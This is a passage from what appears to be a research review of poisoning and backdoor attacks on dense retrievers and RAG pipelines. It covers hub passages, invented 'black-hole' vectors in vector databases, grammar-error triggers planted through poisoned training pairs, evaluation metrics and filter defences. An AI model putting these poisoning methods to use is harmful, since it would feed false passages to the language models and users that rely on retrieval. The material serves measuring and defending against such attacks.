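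The image that ranked first for more than 21,000 captions, or over 84%, needed a sample of only 100 random captions. One reason so few can be enough is that, by the calculation above, the average of 100 queries already points close to the true average, even when the queries are mixed. The success rate is far higher than that of 100 text passages on MS MARCO. This is probably partly because every pixel can be adjusted, but the collection is also about 1,800 times smaller, so each caption has fewer close competitors. The result therefore does not show that images are easier to promote in a search engine with millions of items.

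Zhang and colleagues apply the same method to sound recordings. They can also restrict the method to one concept by averaging only the captions that mention a keyword or lie in one region of the embedding space. They sample as few as about 20 queries for this.

A vector database stores embeddings alongside the texts they represent, and many people download collections with embeddings already computed. The "black-hole" attack in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) adds invented vectors to such a database and attaches harmful text to them. The attacker does not need to craft text that would produce these vectors, because the database does not check that the text and vector match.

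The attack places these vectors at the centres of groups of stored vectors, where the researchers found almost no genuine ones. In high dimensions, a centre can be nearly empty and still be relatively close to the vectors around it. If stored vectors scatter around a centre in many independent directions with total variance $m$, the squared distance from one of them to the centre is about $m$. The squared distance between two of them is about $2m$, because both deviate from the centre and their deviations are usually close to perpendicular. A typical vector is therefore closer to the centre than to another typical vector.

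However, an invented vector has to be closer to a query than the nearest genuine vectors, not just closer than a typical one. Li and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed vectors, the centre is still the nearest neighbour when the number of dimensions with substantial variance is large compared with the logarithm of the number of vectors. This advantage shrinks as the database grows, which their measurements on real embeddings confirm for a single centre. They restore it by dividing the database into more than 3,000 groups and placing invented vectors at the centre of each, so that each one only has to compete with nearby genuine ones.

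When invented vectors made up 1% of the database and the search was exact, at least one appeared in the top ten for 90% to 94% of queries on HotpotQA, 70% to 80% on Natural Questions and 46% to 72% on MS MARCO, depending on the embedding model. The invented vectors filled 68% to 77% of the top-ten places on HotpotQA but only 30% to 55% on MS MARCO. The paper's text gives this share as roughly 80% across data sets, but its table supports that figure only for HotpotQA.

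A rate of 1% is modest for data poisoning but very high for a hub attack, about 8,000 times the share of the ten Harry Potter passages among 8 million. The attacker also needs to write vectors into the database or into a data set that the victim downloads. The operator can remove the invented vectors by computing the embeddings from the texts.

In their most informative experiment, Li and colleagues used queries from unrelated public data sets in place of the stored documents. They embedded these queries with the victim's model, grouped them, and placed the invented vectors at the group averages. On six of 14 data sets this worked better than using the victim's own documents, and on Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about the climate, the vectors filled 98.3% of the top-ten places. According to the derivation, the best target is the average of the queries, not of the documents, and queries from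 different sources are apparently similar enough to substitute for one another. The attack had little effect on four data sets because their queries and documents have similar embeddings, which makes genuine documents harder to outrank. On Quora, for example, both are questions.

### Similarity without negatives

None of these attacks uses a contrastive loss. Zhong and colleagues, GASLITE, *TROPT* and the image hubs all maximise similarity to a set of queries or to its average, with no term that lowers the passage's similarity to other queries or compares it with other passages. Li, Lupart and colleagues use a loss with a repelling term, but that term acts on the words of the copied document, not on competing vectors. The black-hole attack only calculates averages, so it has no loss to minimise. Contrastive objectives for fixed retrievers appear in MCARA, which repels the document from its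 neighbours, and in BadRAG, which uses clean queries as negatives.

Negative queries are of no use to an attacker who targets every query. An attacker who targets one topic could use them to keep the passage out of unrelated results, but a small calculation suggests that this is often unnecessary. Let the average of all queries be (0.2, 0), which corresponds to an average cosine of 0.04 between queries, and let the topic's average be (0.2, 0.77), which has a length of about 0.8. A passage that points along the topic's average has a mean similarity of 0.8 to the topic's queries and 0.05 to all queries. A contrastive loss could remove the shared first component and move the passage to (0, 1), which would lower these similarities to 0.77 and 0. The passage would lose 0.03 in similarity to the topic, while its similarity to all queries was already far too low to place it in unrelated results.

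BadRAG needs negatives because the embeddings of clean and triggered queries point in mostly the same direction. Some retrievers give even unrelated texts high cosine similarity, so topics overlap in a similar way, and negatives might be worth using there too. None of the hub studies appears to have compared a contrastive objective with plain similarity on the same topic and retriever.

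## Whether the contrastive objective itself is the weakness

Attackers who write passages for many queries mostly don't use a contrastive loss, but the retrievers they target were generally trained with one. The argument that this loss is itself the weakness has two premises. First, the loss rewards any feature that separates passages labeled relevant from negatives, even one unrelated to meaning. Second, it constrains only the texts sampled in training, a tiny part of what a search engine may later hold. If the argument is right, contrastively trained retrievers should be especially easy to manipulate, because an attacker can plant a feature in the training pairs or look for text that training never covered.

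Both premises are true, but contrastive training makes a retriever especially vulnerable only if retrievers trained in other ways are harder to attack.

### The case against the loss

Long and colleagues call the contrastive loss "notably sensitive to grammatical errors", which they say surprised them. They had expected the loss to hinder the attacker, because it supervises a model more weakly than a classifier's loss does and should make a trigger harder to learn.

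A better argument than theirs starts from the fact that the loss depends only on differences between a query's scores. Take a retriever whose vectors all have length 1. Shrink every vector by a factor of $\sqrt{1-h}$ and append one extra entry, $\sqrt{h}$, which is the same for every query and passage. The vectors still have length 1, and each score $s$ becomes

$$s'=(1-h)\,s+h$$

The rankings stay the same. The constant $h$ cancels out of the softmax, and lowering the temperature from $\tau$ to $(1-h)\tau$ makes up for the smaller differences, so the loss stays the same too. But a passage whose vector lies entirely along the extra entry now scores $\sqrt{h}$ with every query. If a query's top-k cutoff was $s_k$ before the change, this passage gets in when

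$$s_k<\frac{\sqrt{h}}{1+\sqrt{h}}$$

With $h$ = 0.64, it enters the results of every query whose cutoff was below 0.44. For example, a cutoff of 0.40 becomes 0.78, and the passage scores 0.80. Queries whose cutoff was 0.5 or higher are safe for any $h$, since the right-hand side never exceeds 0.5. The two retrievers have equal losses and benchmark scores, but only one has room for such a hub. An attacker would still have to find a text that produces the hub's vector.

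Real retrievers differ in this way. If the vectors of unrelated texts pointed in random directions in 768 dimensions, their cosines would be around 0.04. Li and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.80 between documents about finance in the smallest Qwen3 embedding model, fine-tuned on MS MARCO. When their April 2026 study, *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, then added a penalty for high average similarity to the training loss, the average fell to 0.14, while nDCG@10 on the same collection stayed at 0.355.

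This experiment changed the loss while keeping the encoder and the data, but it doesn't settle the question. Li and colleagues tested the new model on typos, synonyms and other rewordings of queries and found no consistent improvement. They did not test it against planted passages, where a benefit should appear if the argument is right.

### Other losses and the same trigger

The contrastive loss is a classifier's loss in which the labels are the candidate passages. Suppose that an attacker wants a text classifier to link a trigger to a target label. Let $e(x)$ be 1 if the input $x$ contains the trigger, let $a$ be the bonus that the trigger adds to the target label's score, and let $P_t$ be the softmax weight of that label. Then

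$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}=-e(x)\,(y_t-P_t)$$

where $y_t$ is 1 if the training example carries the target label and 0 otherwise. This has the same form as the gradient for the grammar trigger, $-\frac{1}{\tau}\,e(q)\,(e(p_+)-W)$, in which $W$ is the weight of all the passages with errors. In both cases, training strengthens the bonus until the marked answer holds nearly all the weight. Attackers do plant backdoors in classifiers. Long and colleagues cite several examples, including clean-label attacks and work by Qi and colleagues that used sentence structure and word substitutions as triggers.

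A retriever can also learn the trigger from a loss without negatives. Suppose a developer trains it to predict a relevance score of 1 for each marked pair and penalises the squared error. The question about the bad guy in The Lord of the Rings scored 0.6 with its positive. If both texts contain errors, the derivative of the loss with respect to the bonus is −2 × (1 − 0.6) = −0.8, so training again raises the bonus. If a second, clean model supplies the target instead, and also gives the pair 0.6, the derivative is zero. Both cases use the same squared-error formula, so whether the retriever learns the trigger depends on where the target comes from.

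Testing whether the contrastive loss is worse than these alternatives would require training the same encoder on the same clean and poisoned pairs, once with each loss, and comparing the retrievers at equal search quality. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Long and colleagues trained only with the contrastive loss, so their results show that a retriever trained this way learns the trigger, but not that it does so more readily than it would with another loss. Even under that one loss, the attack's success ranged from 3% to 60% depending on the negatives, and from 2% for preposition errors to 20% for verb-form errors. The loss formula has no term for verbs or prepositions, so the difference between error types must come from the texts and from what the encoder picks up in them.

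Several attacks work without any contrastive training by the attacker. CAREAttack edits the victim model's weights using a margin loss and a least-squares formula, and Zhong and colleagues maximise a passage's average similarity to a set of queries. Neither method depends on how the victim learned its weights. However, these attacks do not show that the contrastive objective is sound, because the victims in those experiments were themselves trained contrastively.

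### Eight retrievers under the same attack

A retriever's weakness could come from the contrastive loss, the training data, or a design that compresses each text into one vector and ranks by dot product or cosine similarity. Comparing retrievers helps separate these causes, provided the retrievers do not differ in all three at once.

Li and colleagues ran the largest such comparison on recent models. With full access to each retriever's weights, they used the HotFlip search from the earlier hub attacks to write 50 passages of 50 word pieces each. They planted the passages in collections of millions and tested them on new queries. The table gives the percentage of queries with a planted passage in the top 20, averaged over five runs. Contriever and BGE-M3 use BERT-style encoders, and the other six started as large language models.

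| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8 | 89.3 | 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2 | 6.1 | 55.0 |
| Linq | 14.8 | 0.7 | 43.8 |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9 | 10.1 | 24.1 |
| DIVER | 20.7 | 8.4 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3 (8 billion parameters) | 5.2 | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| ReasonIR | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| GTE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Contriever and Qwen3 were both trained with a contrastive loss, but the attack succeeded on 89.3% of MS MARCO queries against Contriever and 0.3% against Qwen3. A contrastive loss alone therefore does not make a retriever easy to attack. It could still contribute, but the study cannot isolate its effect because it used already trained models, which differ in temperature, negatives and training stages.

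Size explains part of the range. Within the Qwen3 family, success on HotpotQA fell from 25.1% for the smallest model to 11.0% for the largest, although on Natural Questions the middle model did slightly better than the largest. Size and architecture do not explain all of it. ReasonEmbed builds on a Qwen3 language model but was much easier to attack than the Qwen3 retriever, probably because it was trained differently. Li and colleagues could not explain GTE's perfect score because its developers have not documented its training in detail. GTE's encoder lets every word piece draw on the text both before and after it, unlike most language models. When Li and colleagues converted the smallest Qwen3 model to work this way, it did not become consistently more stable under reworded queries, but they did not test the converted model on planted passages.

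The low rates partly reflect how well HotFlip searches. Newer methods beat it on other retrievers, so GTE's zeros do not prove that no hub passage exists for it. Resistance to planted passages is also weak evidence of resistance to other attacks. The smallest Qwen3 model is fairly resistant here, but CAREAttack's edit of the same model almost always promoted on-topic passages.

If the shared contrastive loss left the same weakness in every retriever, passages written to attack one should also work on the others. Li and colleagues inserted the 50 passages written for each model into the collections searched by the others, and every success rate was below 1%, even against Contriever, the easiest target. This is evidence against a common weakness, but the loss could still leave a different weakness in each model.

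Other kinds of text do transfer between models. Li and Lupart describe their attack, which imitates the vector of an existing document, as transferable. Chang and colleagues' prefixes, made for single queries on an OpenAI model, reached the top five on other models 74% of the time on average. The near-zero transfer rates may therefore be due more to HotFlip's gibberish than to the retrievers.

### One vector, its length and its direction

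Ben-Tov and Sharif tested GASLITE on nine retrievers and found that models using dot products were more vulnerable than those using cosine. The planted passages had much longer vectors than ordinary ones, and the attack succeeded more on the models where it could lengthen them most, with Contriever an extreme case.

The dot product alone does not explain the weakness either. DPR and ANCE also use it, but were far less vulnerable than Contriever in the experiments by Zhong and colleagues. Another dot-product model, mMPNet, limited how long the planted vectors could become. Ben-Tov and Sharif do not establish what in each model permits or prevents long vectors.

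Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so differences among the cosine models must come from direction. E5 was consistently easier to attack than MiniLM, and unrelated texts have high similarity in E5 but not in MiniLM. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern on MS MARCO, where average similarity had a correlation of 0.91 with the success of planted passages. They measured this across only seven retrievers, leaving out Contriever so that vector length wouldn't distort the result. Ben-Tov and Sharif say their own finding is a correlation and that its cause is unknown. Both findings fit the earlier calculation with the extra entry, in which the loss permits high average similarity but doesn't require it.

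Zhong and colleagues tested whether using a single vector per text matters by attacking ColBERT, which keeps a vector for every word piece. ColBERT finds the best match in the passage for each piece of the query and adds up these similarities. It also learns by scoring right passages above wrong ones, so the comparison changes the design more than the type of loss. At least one of fifty planted passages reached the top 20 for 11.5% of Natural Questions queries, compared with 34.3% for ANCE and 80.9% for the fine-tuned Contriever, all three models having been trained on MS MARCO. When the passages for ColBERT were 250 word pieces long instead of 50, the rate rose to 20.1%, slightly higher than for the DPR model trained on Natural Questions. Zhong and colleagues suggest that changing one word piece affects ColBERT's score less, which makes the search harder. Using several vectors per text may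 therefore make the attack harder without removing the weakness.

BM25 never returned a planted passage, even when Zhong and colleagues optimised the text for BM25. The optimisation produced passages such as the word "what" repeated 50 times. But BM25 has no loss, no embeddings and no training data, so its robustness is compatible with all three explanations.

A model's design also determines which attacks work on it. In the MCARA experiments by Liu and colleagues, query-word stuffing beat PRADA and PAT, both made for re-ranking models. PAT brought only 43.1% of the mixed set into the dense retriever's top 100. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in architecture. The comparison shows that an attack has to suit its target, but not that dense retrievers are easier to attack than re-rankers.

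Natural hubs provide the clearest evidence that design can matter even when the loss is unchanged. Pooling is the step in which an encoder combines the vectors of a text's word pieces into one embedding. In *HypRAG*, Madhu, Bui and colleagues (2026) trained retrievers with the InfoNCE loss in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry meant to suit hierarchies of topics, and compared two kinds of pooling in the same model. One takes the vector of a special marker token, and the other averages all the vectors, giving more weight to those far from the centre.

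The experiment ran 6,980 queries on 100,000 MS MARCO passages and recorded the top ten results for each. If the retriever had picked passages at random, about 50% of the collection would never have appeared. The actual share was 61.6% with the weighted average and 97.45% with the marker token, where about 2,550 passages filled all 69,800 places. For a non-hyperbolic model that averaged its vectors, the share was 74.3%, but that model differs in geometry as well as pooling.

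Madhu and colleagues attribute hubs to averaging, which tends to pull vectors towards the centre. This cannot explain the marker-token result, because that method averages nothing. The marker-token version was also much weaker on a general benchmark (49.3 compared with 56.4), so poor training may have caused some of its hubs. Madhu and colleagues also did not plant any passages. An attacker has fewer central documents to copy when a model has fewer natural hubs, but may still be able to write a new one.

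### The same loss with different training data

Zhong and colleagues attacked two versions of DPR that share an encoder design, a loss and dot-product scoring. One was trained only on Natural Questions and the other on several datasets. On Natural Questions, 50 planted passages succeeded less often against the first version, both in the original experiment and when Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas reran the code. The gap in the original experiment was 9.5 percentage points on Natural Questions and 2.4 points (13.9% and 16.3%) on MS MARCO, which neither version had trained on.

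These results suggest that a retriever is harder to attack on the kind of question it trained on, perhaps because training gives genuine answers higher scores and so raises the cutoff. Ben-Tov and Sharif suspect the same, noting that Contriever, which did not train on MS MARCO, can be fooled on that dataset even by passages that just repeat query words. Xue and colleagues' triggered passages showed the same pattern on DPR and ANCE.

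Contriever can also be compared before and after fine-tuning on MS MARCO. Both training stages use a contrastive loss, the first on pairs cut from unlabelled text and the second on real queries with marked answers. This comparison is less reliable because the original study and the rerun disagree widely on how much fine-tuning protects against a single planted passage. If the rerun is right, labelled data gives little protection against an attacker with 50 passages, at least on questions from another source.

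For planted passages, there is thus stronger evidence against the design and the data than against the loss, which almost no experiment has varied. Grammar triggers, by contrast, cannot arise without the poisoned pairs. The squared-error calculation suggests that replacing the contrastive loss would not remove these triggers if the new loss still treated those pairs as correct.

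## Measuring ranking manipulation alongside retrieval quality

Most attack studies report a retrieval score on ordinary queries and an attack success rate. The retrieval score can stay almost the same even when an attack controls the results for every query it targets. The success rate depends on choices that vary between studies, such as how many passages the attacker plants, so two attacks with the same rate can differ greatly in strength.

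### Why the average hardly moves

Suppose that one query in 1,000 contains a trigger, and that the backdoor lowers nDCG@10 for such queries from 0.60 to 0.20. The change in the mean over all queries is the share of triggered queries times the change for each of them:

$$0.001\times(0.20-0.60)=-0.0004$$

A mean of 0.6000 becomes 0.5996. On a search engine with ten million queries a day, this would be 10,000 spoiled searches daily.

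Harmless differences between two retrievers are usually larger than the drop that the backdoor causes. The standard MS MARCO test set has 6,980 queries. If two clean versions of a retriever differ by about 0.2 on a typical query, in random directions, the difference between their means has a standard error of $0.2/\sqrt{6980}$, or about 0.0024, which is six times the backdoor's drop. A smaller test set may not contain the trigger at all. The chance of this is 74% with 300 queries, the number in the fact-checking set SciFact.

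Averages also miss an attacker's passage that ranks just below the correct one. An evaluator therefore has to test triggered queries separately and check whether the attacker's passages appear among the results.

### Four outcomes for each query

Long and colleagues do both in their study of grammar triggers. Their stricter measure, safe retrieval accuracy at k, requires the correct passage and none of the attacker's in the top k. Together with the two usual measures, it divides the queries into four groups. If $A$ is ordinary accuracy, $S$ is safe accuracy and $R$ is the attack success rate, all at the same k, then

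- $S$ is the share of queries that return only the correct passage,
- $A-S$ is the share that return both kinds of passage,
- $R-(A-S)$ is the share that return only the attacker's,
- $1-S-R$ is the share that return neither.

For Natural Questions queries with errors, the poisoned DPR has an accuracy at 50 of 72.52%, a safe accuracy of 42.02% and an attack success rate of 46.04%. This means 30.50% of these queries return both a correct passage and an attacker's passage, and 15.54% return an attacker's passage but no correct one. The table gives the same percentages for the other values of k that Long and colleagues report.

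| k | Only the correct passage | Both | Only the attacker's | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.60 | 5.29 | 13.63 | 38.48 |
| 10 | 45.98 | 10.75 | 15.32 | 27.95 |
| 25 | 45.71 | 20.58 | 16.04 | 17.67 |
| 50 | 42.02 | 30.50 | 15.54 | 11.94 |

Between k = 5 and k = 50, the attack success rate rises by 27 points, but 25 of those points come from queries that also return the correct passage. In a RAG system, a language model that receives both the correct passage and the attacker's can still use the correct one, while a model that receives only the attacker's must rely on its own knowledge. Most successful attacks at k = 50 are therefore the less harmful kind.

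Ordinary accuracy can be high even when few results are free of the attacker's text. On TriviaQA at k = 50, the poisoned retriever finds the correct passage for 77% of queries with errors, but its safe accuracy is only 22%. Increasing k from 5 to 50 raises ordinary accuracy by 20 points and lowers safe accuracy by 18.

Safe accuracy is hard to interpret alone. A planted passage at rank 50 lowers it as much as one at rank 1, and a low value can also come from poor retrieval. It also falls slightly without a backdoor, because planted passages turn up by chance. Fifty passages drawn at random from the collection would include at least one planted passage for about 2.4% of queries. The unpoisoned DPR retrieves at least one for 1.6% to 2.2% of clean queries.

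### The missing baseline

On Natural Questions, the poisoned DPR's accuracy at 5 is 19.5 points lower on queries with errors than on clean ones. Long and colleagues do not report the unpoisoned DPR's accuracy on the same queries, even in their appendices, so the backdoor's share of this drop is unknown.

The appendices include a baseline for attack success from the Contriever experiment. At k = 25, queries with errors retrieve one of the attacker's passages 35.54% of the time with the poisoned Contriever and 8.86% with the unpoisoned one, so about a quarter of the measured success would have occurred without poisoned training. At k = 1, the rates are 3.19% and 0.38%, and the proportion is about an eighth. If the planted passages made up the same share of the collection as in the main experiment, chance alone would give about 1.2% at k = 25. The unpoisoned Contriever's rate is well above that,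 so it seems to match errors with errors to some extent.

The April 2026 comparison of eight retrievers by Li and colleagues indicates how much accuracy retrievers can lose even when no one has manipulated them. They altered queries in five ways and measured the fall in nDCG@10 as a percentage of the original score, averaged over five random seeds.

| Change to the query | Fall in nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
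| One misspelled keyword | On MS MARCO, about 42% for Contriever, 27% for DIVER and ReasonEmbed, 17% for BGE-M3, and 6–12% for Qwen3, Linq and GTE; on Natural Questions, about 24% for Contriever |
| One word replaced with a synonym | 22–27% on MS MARCO |
| Whole query paraphrased | 13–20% on MS MARCO, about 3% on HotpotQA |
| Articles and other very common words removed | 3–10% on MS MARCO, but about 20% for BGE-M3 on Natural Questions |
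| Two words swapped | About 3% for Contriever on Natural Questions |

Query length may explain some of the variation. MS MARCO queries average six words and HotpotQA queries almost 18, so changing one word alters a larger share of a typical MS MARCO query.

These figures can't simply be subtracted from the results for grammar triggers, which used a different retriever, a different score and a mixture of errors, but they show that the correction could be large. If the unpoisoned DPR lost 24% of its accuracy at 5, as Contriever lost 24% of its nDCG on Natural Questions, its accuracy would fall by 16.4 points, and the backdoor would account for only about 3 points of the 19.5-point drop. If it lost 6%, like the most stable models on MS MARCO, the backdoor would account for about 15 points.

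The four groups put an upper limit on the effect of displacement without requiring a second retriever. An attacker's passage can push the correct one out of the top five only if it is in the top five itself. At k = 5, 13.6% of queries with errors return an attacker's passage without the correct one, so displacement can explain at most 13.6 of the 19.5 points. At least 5.9 points must come from weaker matching between queries with errors and their correct passages. The errors themselves or the poisoned training could have caused this weaker matching.

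A complete test would run both the unpoisoned and the poisoned retriever on clean queries and on queries with errors. The backdoor's effect would be the poisoned retriever's drop in retrieval quality from clean queries to queries with errors, minus the unpoisoned retriever's drop. Running the poisoned retriever again without the planted passages would show how much of this effect comes from those passages displacing relevant ones.

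### What an attack success rate depends on

The number of planted passages can change how two retrievers compare. With ten passages on HotpotQA, the white-box attack that Li and colleagues tested reached the top 20 for 0.8% of queries on Qwen3 and 3.7% on DIVER, so Qwen3 looked almost five times as resistant. With 50 passages, the rates were 11.0% and 13.5%. On MS MARCO, the same increase raised Contriever's rate from 49.0% to 89.3%.

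Results also vary randomly between runs. For Contriever with ten passages on MS MARCO, the standard deviation across five runs was 8.1 points, so a single run could easily have given 41% or 57%. Many attack studies report only one figure for each setting.

The effect of collection size depends on whether the attacker plants a fixed number of passages or a fixed share. Long and colleagues kept the share at 0.048% when they cut their collection from 21 million passages to 210,000, and attack success on WebQuestions at k = 25 fell from 26.72% to 11.76%.

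A simple model gives one possible reason. In it, a query's scores with unrelated passages follow a normal distribution, and the attacker's passages receive a bonus of one standard deviation. To enter the top five of 210,000 passages, a passage must score about 4.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the bonus makes this about 45 times as likely. Among 21 million passages, the cutoff is about 5.0 standard deviations, and the bonus makes reaching it about 115 times as likely. If planted passages remain 0.048% of the collection, the chance that at least one gets in rises from about 10% to 24%. If the attacker plants 100 passages in both collections, the chance falls from about 10% to 0.3%. Keeping the share fixed therefore makes an attack look more effective in larger collections, although the attacker would have to plant 100 times as many passages.

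Attacks also succeed more often when the attacker knows the test queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif found much lower success rates for unseen mixed queries. In the comparison of eight retrievers, Li and colleagues prepared their passages on training queries and tested them on others. This lowers the measured success rates but makes them more relevant to an attacker who cannot predict what people will ask.

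### How many results and how high

The attack success rate counts a query once, whether the attacker has one passage in the top ten or all ten. For their black-hole attack, which plants invented vectors in a database, Li and colleagues (a different team) also measure the share of the top k places that the attacker's items occupy, averaged over all queries, and the rank of the first such item. The table gives their results for the BGE embedding model with exact search and k = 10. The third and fifth columns are calculated from the others.

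| Collection | Attack success rate | Attacker's items per affected query | First rank, as reported | First rank, affected queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 94.40% | 7.7 | 3.58 | 3.1 |
| Natural Questions | 80.30% | 7.2 | 4.90 | 3.4 |
| MS MARCO | 46.23% | 6.4 | 7.42 | 3.3 |

The occupied share on MS MARCO is 29.62%. Since the attack succeeds on 46% of queries, it takes most of the results, on average, when it succeeds. The success rate alone would not distinguish this from an attack that places only one item in the results of each of those queries.

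The reported first ranks conflict with their own definition, which excludes queries without any of the attacker's items. If affected MS MARCO queries have an average of 6.4 attacker's items in the top ten, the average rank of the first one cannot be worse than 4.6. The reported 7.42 is possible only if the average includes queries without any of these items, and it fits if each of those queries counts as rank 11. Removing them gives about 3.3, almost the same as on the other two collections. The attacker's items therefore appear for fewer queries on MS MARCO but rank about as high, although the reported figures make them seem to rank much lower.

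None of these measures detects an attack that only suppresses evidence, such as one of Xu and colleagues' attacks on search agents. That attack makes the retriever return ordinary but useless passages, so there are no attacker passages to count. The appropriate measure is retrieval accuracy on triggered queries, which makes a baseline on those queries even more important.

### Useful passages without a label

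Retrieval accuracy and nDCG depend on which passages are marked as relevant. According to Li and colleagues' comparison of the eight retrievers, MS MARCO's test queries have an average of 1.1 marked passages each, out of 8.8 million. TREC DL 19 has 43 queries on the same collection, labelled far more thoroughly, with an average of 95.4 marked passages each. Most of the useful passages for MS MARCO's test queries are therefore probably unmarked, and both metrics count them as irrelevant.

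Missing relevance labels can hide a successful attack. Suppose that five passages answer a query equally well and rank first to fifth, but only the first is labeled relevant. An attacker's four passages then take ranks 2 to 5 and push the other useful ones down to ranks 6 to 9. nDCG@10 stays at 1.00 because the labeled passage still ranks first. If all five useful passages were labeled, nDCG@10 would fall to 0.78 and nDCG@5 to 0.34. A RAG system that reads the top five results would lose four of its five good sources.

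Missing labels can also make a better system look worse. *Rank1* (2025), which introduces models for reordering search results, describes this problem on TREC DL 19. The new models initially scored well below older ones. The researchers then examined the top-ten results that were unlabelled or counted as wrong. They found that 70.6% of the unlabelled results from one older model were relevant, compared with 86.8% from one of the new models. With the added labels, the 7-billion-parameter version of Rank1 overtook an older model of the same size, 78.6 to 76.8. The developers did this labelling themselves, so the result may favour their own models. Still, a backdoored retriever and its clean original can also differ in how many labelled passages they return, and a small gap between their scores may reflect only that difference.

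*Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) studies "false misses" in conversational search, where the labels count a retrieval as failed although the results contain the answer. With one strong retriever, the answer was in a document the benchmark had selected as a hard negative for the same question in 41% of false misses, and in a near-copy of a marked document in 14%. Contrastive training has the same problem with false negatives, so a retriever may be trained on wrong labels and then scored against similar ones.

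*Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) compares the scores of 25 retrieval systems before and after adding missing relevance labels. The share of queries with at least one relevant result in the top ten rose for all 25, but nDCG@10 fell for most of them. It fell because nDCG divides a ranking's score by that of an ideal ranking, and the newly labeled relevant passages raised the ideal score more than the actual one. Scores for a clean and a tampered retriever are therefore comparable only when they are based on the same labels.

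Language models can help with labelling, but they make mistakes. In *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, the language model phi-4 judged passages one at a time and accepted 59% of those the benchmark marked as correct and 8% of those annotators had rejected. Existing labels can be wrong too. In one MS MARCO training example from *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025), the passage marked as correct says a professional ice hockey organisation was founded in 1997, while an unmarked passage gives the correct year, 1917. In an attack study, the researchers know which passages they planted, so they can mark those as wrong themselves rather than rely on a language model that a persuasive false passage could mislead.

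### Success before and after reranking

A passage in the top k may still not reach the language model. Many systems split documents into chunks before encoding them, then choose among the retrieved chunks with a reranker, a model that processes the query and each chunk together. Nie, Li and colleagues tested attacks with and without these steps in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026). Their success rate is the percentage of questions for which the system gives the attacker's answer, so it is not comparable to ASR@k. The table shows the results for Natural Questions with GPT-4o.

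| Attack | Retriever only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.20 | 13.25 |
| Joint-GCG | 94.33 | 32.16 |
| The paper's own attack, CRCP | 92.81 | 92.19 |

The last column adds both steps at once, so it cannot show which one stops the older attacks. Another measurement by Nie and colleagues suggests that chunking accounts for much of the effect. They divided the query's similarity to a document's best chunk by the query's similarity to the whole document. With chunks of 128 characters, the median ratio was 0.32 for PoisonedRAG and 0.30 for Joint-GCG. With 512 characters, it was around 0.7 for both, roughly the level they consider necessary to survive reranking. However, 128 characters is only about 20 English words, much shorter than DPR's 100-word passages, so the small chunks may exaggerate how well an ordinary system resists these attacks.

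CRCP remains effective because its objective includes the reranker's score and rewards text that still makes sense after being cut. When Nie and colleagues optimised only for the retriever, success fell to 14.2%. They call the reranker's score the most important addition, but in their results success fell further without the term for coherent text (to 43.4%) than without the reranker's score (to 55.8%). The attack assumes access to a similar reranker, or at least to its scores.

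The remaining 13% for PoisonedRAG may overstate the attack's remaining effect. With Qwen3-Max as the language model, the full system answered 58.15% of questions correctly with a clean collection and 58.07% under attack, yet the attack's success rate was 12.33%. Most of the attacks counted as successful were probably on questions that the system would have answered wrongly anyway. A success rate for the clean collection would confirm or rule this out, but Nie and colleagues do not report one.

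Reranking does not stop every older attack. Li and colleagues tested their black-hole attack on LongRAG, a question-answering system with a reranker, and success stayed above 80% even with the largest number of candidates they passed to the reranker. The F1 score of the answers fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA. This is probably because a reranker can only rank the candidates it receives, and most of those were the attacker's. An attack that places one passage in the top k depends much more on how the reranker scores that passage, so a study that reports only retrieval results may overestimate the success of single-passage attacks in particular.

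### The figures a study should report

Researchers can compute safe accuracy, the occupied share and the first rank from the ranked lists that an attack experiment already produces. The main extra work is training an untampered retriever in the same way, doing a few more test runs and labelling some results by hand. If the attack changes only documents, researchers can compare the same retriever's results on the collection before and after the change. Reporting the following set would let readers compare studies and separate an attack's effect from ordinary errors.

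| What to report | Under which conditions |
|---|---|
| Retrieval accuracy or nDCG, safe accuracy and attack success rate | Untampered and tampered retriever, each on clean and on triggered queries, at the k that the system uses |
| Retrieval accuracy without the planted passages | Tampered retriever on triggered queries |
| Number of planted passages, size of the collection and success rate expected by chance | Every experiment |
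| Number of test queries and variation between repeated runs | Queries that the attacker did not use, with known queries reported separately |
| Share of results occupied and rank of the first attacker's passage | Ranks for affected queries only, with the number of misses given separately |
| Share of unlabelled results that are useful | A sample from both retrievers, judged without knowing which retriever returned them |
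| Attack success after reranking and in the final answers | The same queries throughout, with the rate of the attacker's answer for a clean collection |
| Frequency of the trigger | Real queries from the kind of system under attack |

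## Defences and what they cost in retrieval quality

An operator can act against a planted passage when it enters the collection, when a query arrives or when the system ranks the results. These defences don't change the retriever's weights, so a backdoor remains in the model even if they keep its effects from reaching users. To remove the backdoor, developers have to change how they train or choose the retriever. Most of these measures make ordinary search worse or slower, but the studies report this less often than they report the drop in attack success.

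### Filters on text and vector length

The simplest filters flag text that people would not write. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and these probabilities are usually very low in a passage optimised one word piece at a time. Researchers often summarise them as perplexity, which rises as the text becomes less predictable.

Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, set a perplexity filter to reject 1% of genuine documents. The filter flagged every passage they had optimised with HotFlip. Those passages had a median perplexity of about 32,000, compared with 41 for ordinary text. It flagged none of the passages they had written in plain English, which put a false claim after the words of the target query and had a median perplexity of 33.

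Long and colleagues found a similar divide. GPT-2's likelihood scores clearly separated ten passages generated by Zhong and colleagues' attack from 210,000 Wikipedia passages, but 100 passages with planted grammar errors scored much like the genuine ones. Some optimised text also gets past this kind of filter. The texts that Li, Lupart and colleagues rebuilt from altered vectors had an average perplexity of 231 on Natural Questions, against 8,022 for HotFlip. On Quora, a perplexity filter poorly separated their documents from the genuine top results.

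A false-alarm rate of 1% would remove 210,000 of the 21 million Wikipedia passages that DPR searches. It would probably remove a larger share of passages with tables, lists of names or foreign words, because these are also hard for a language model to predict.

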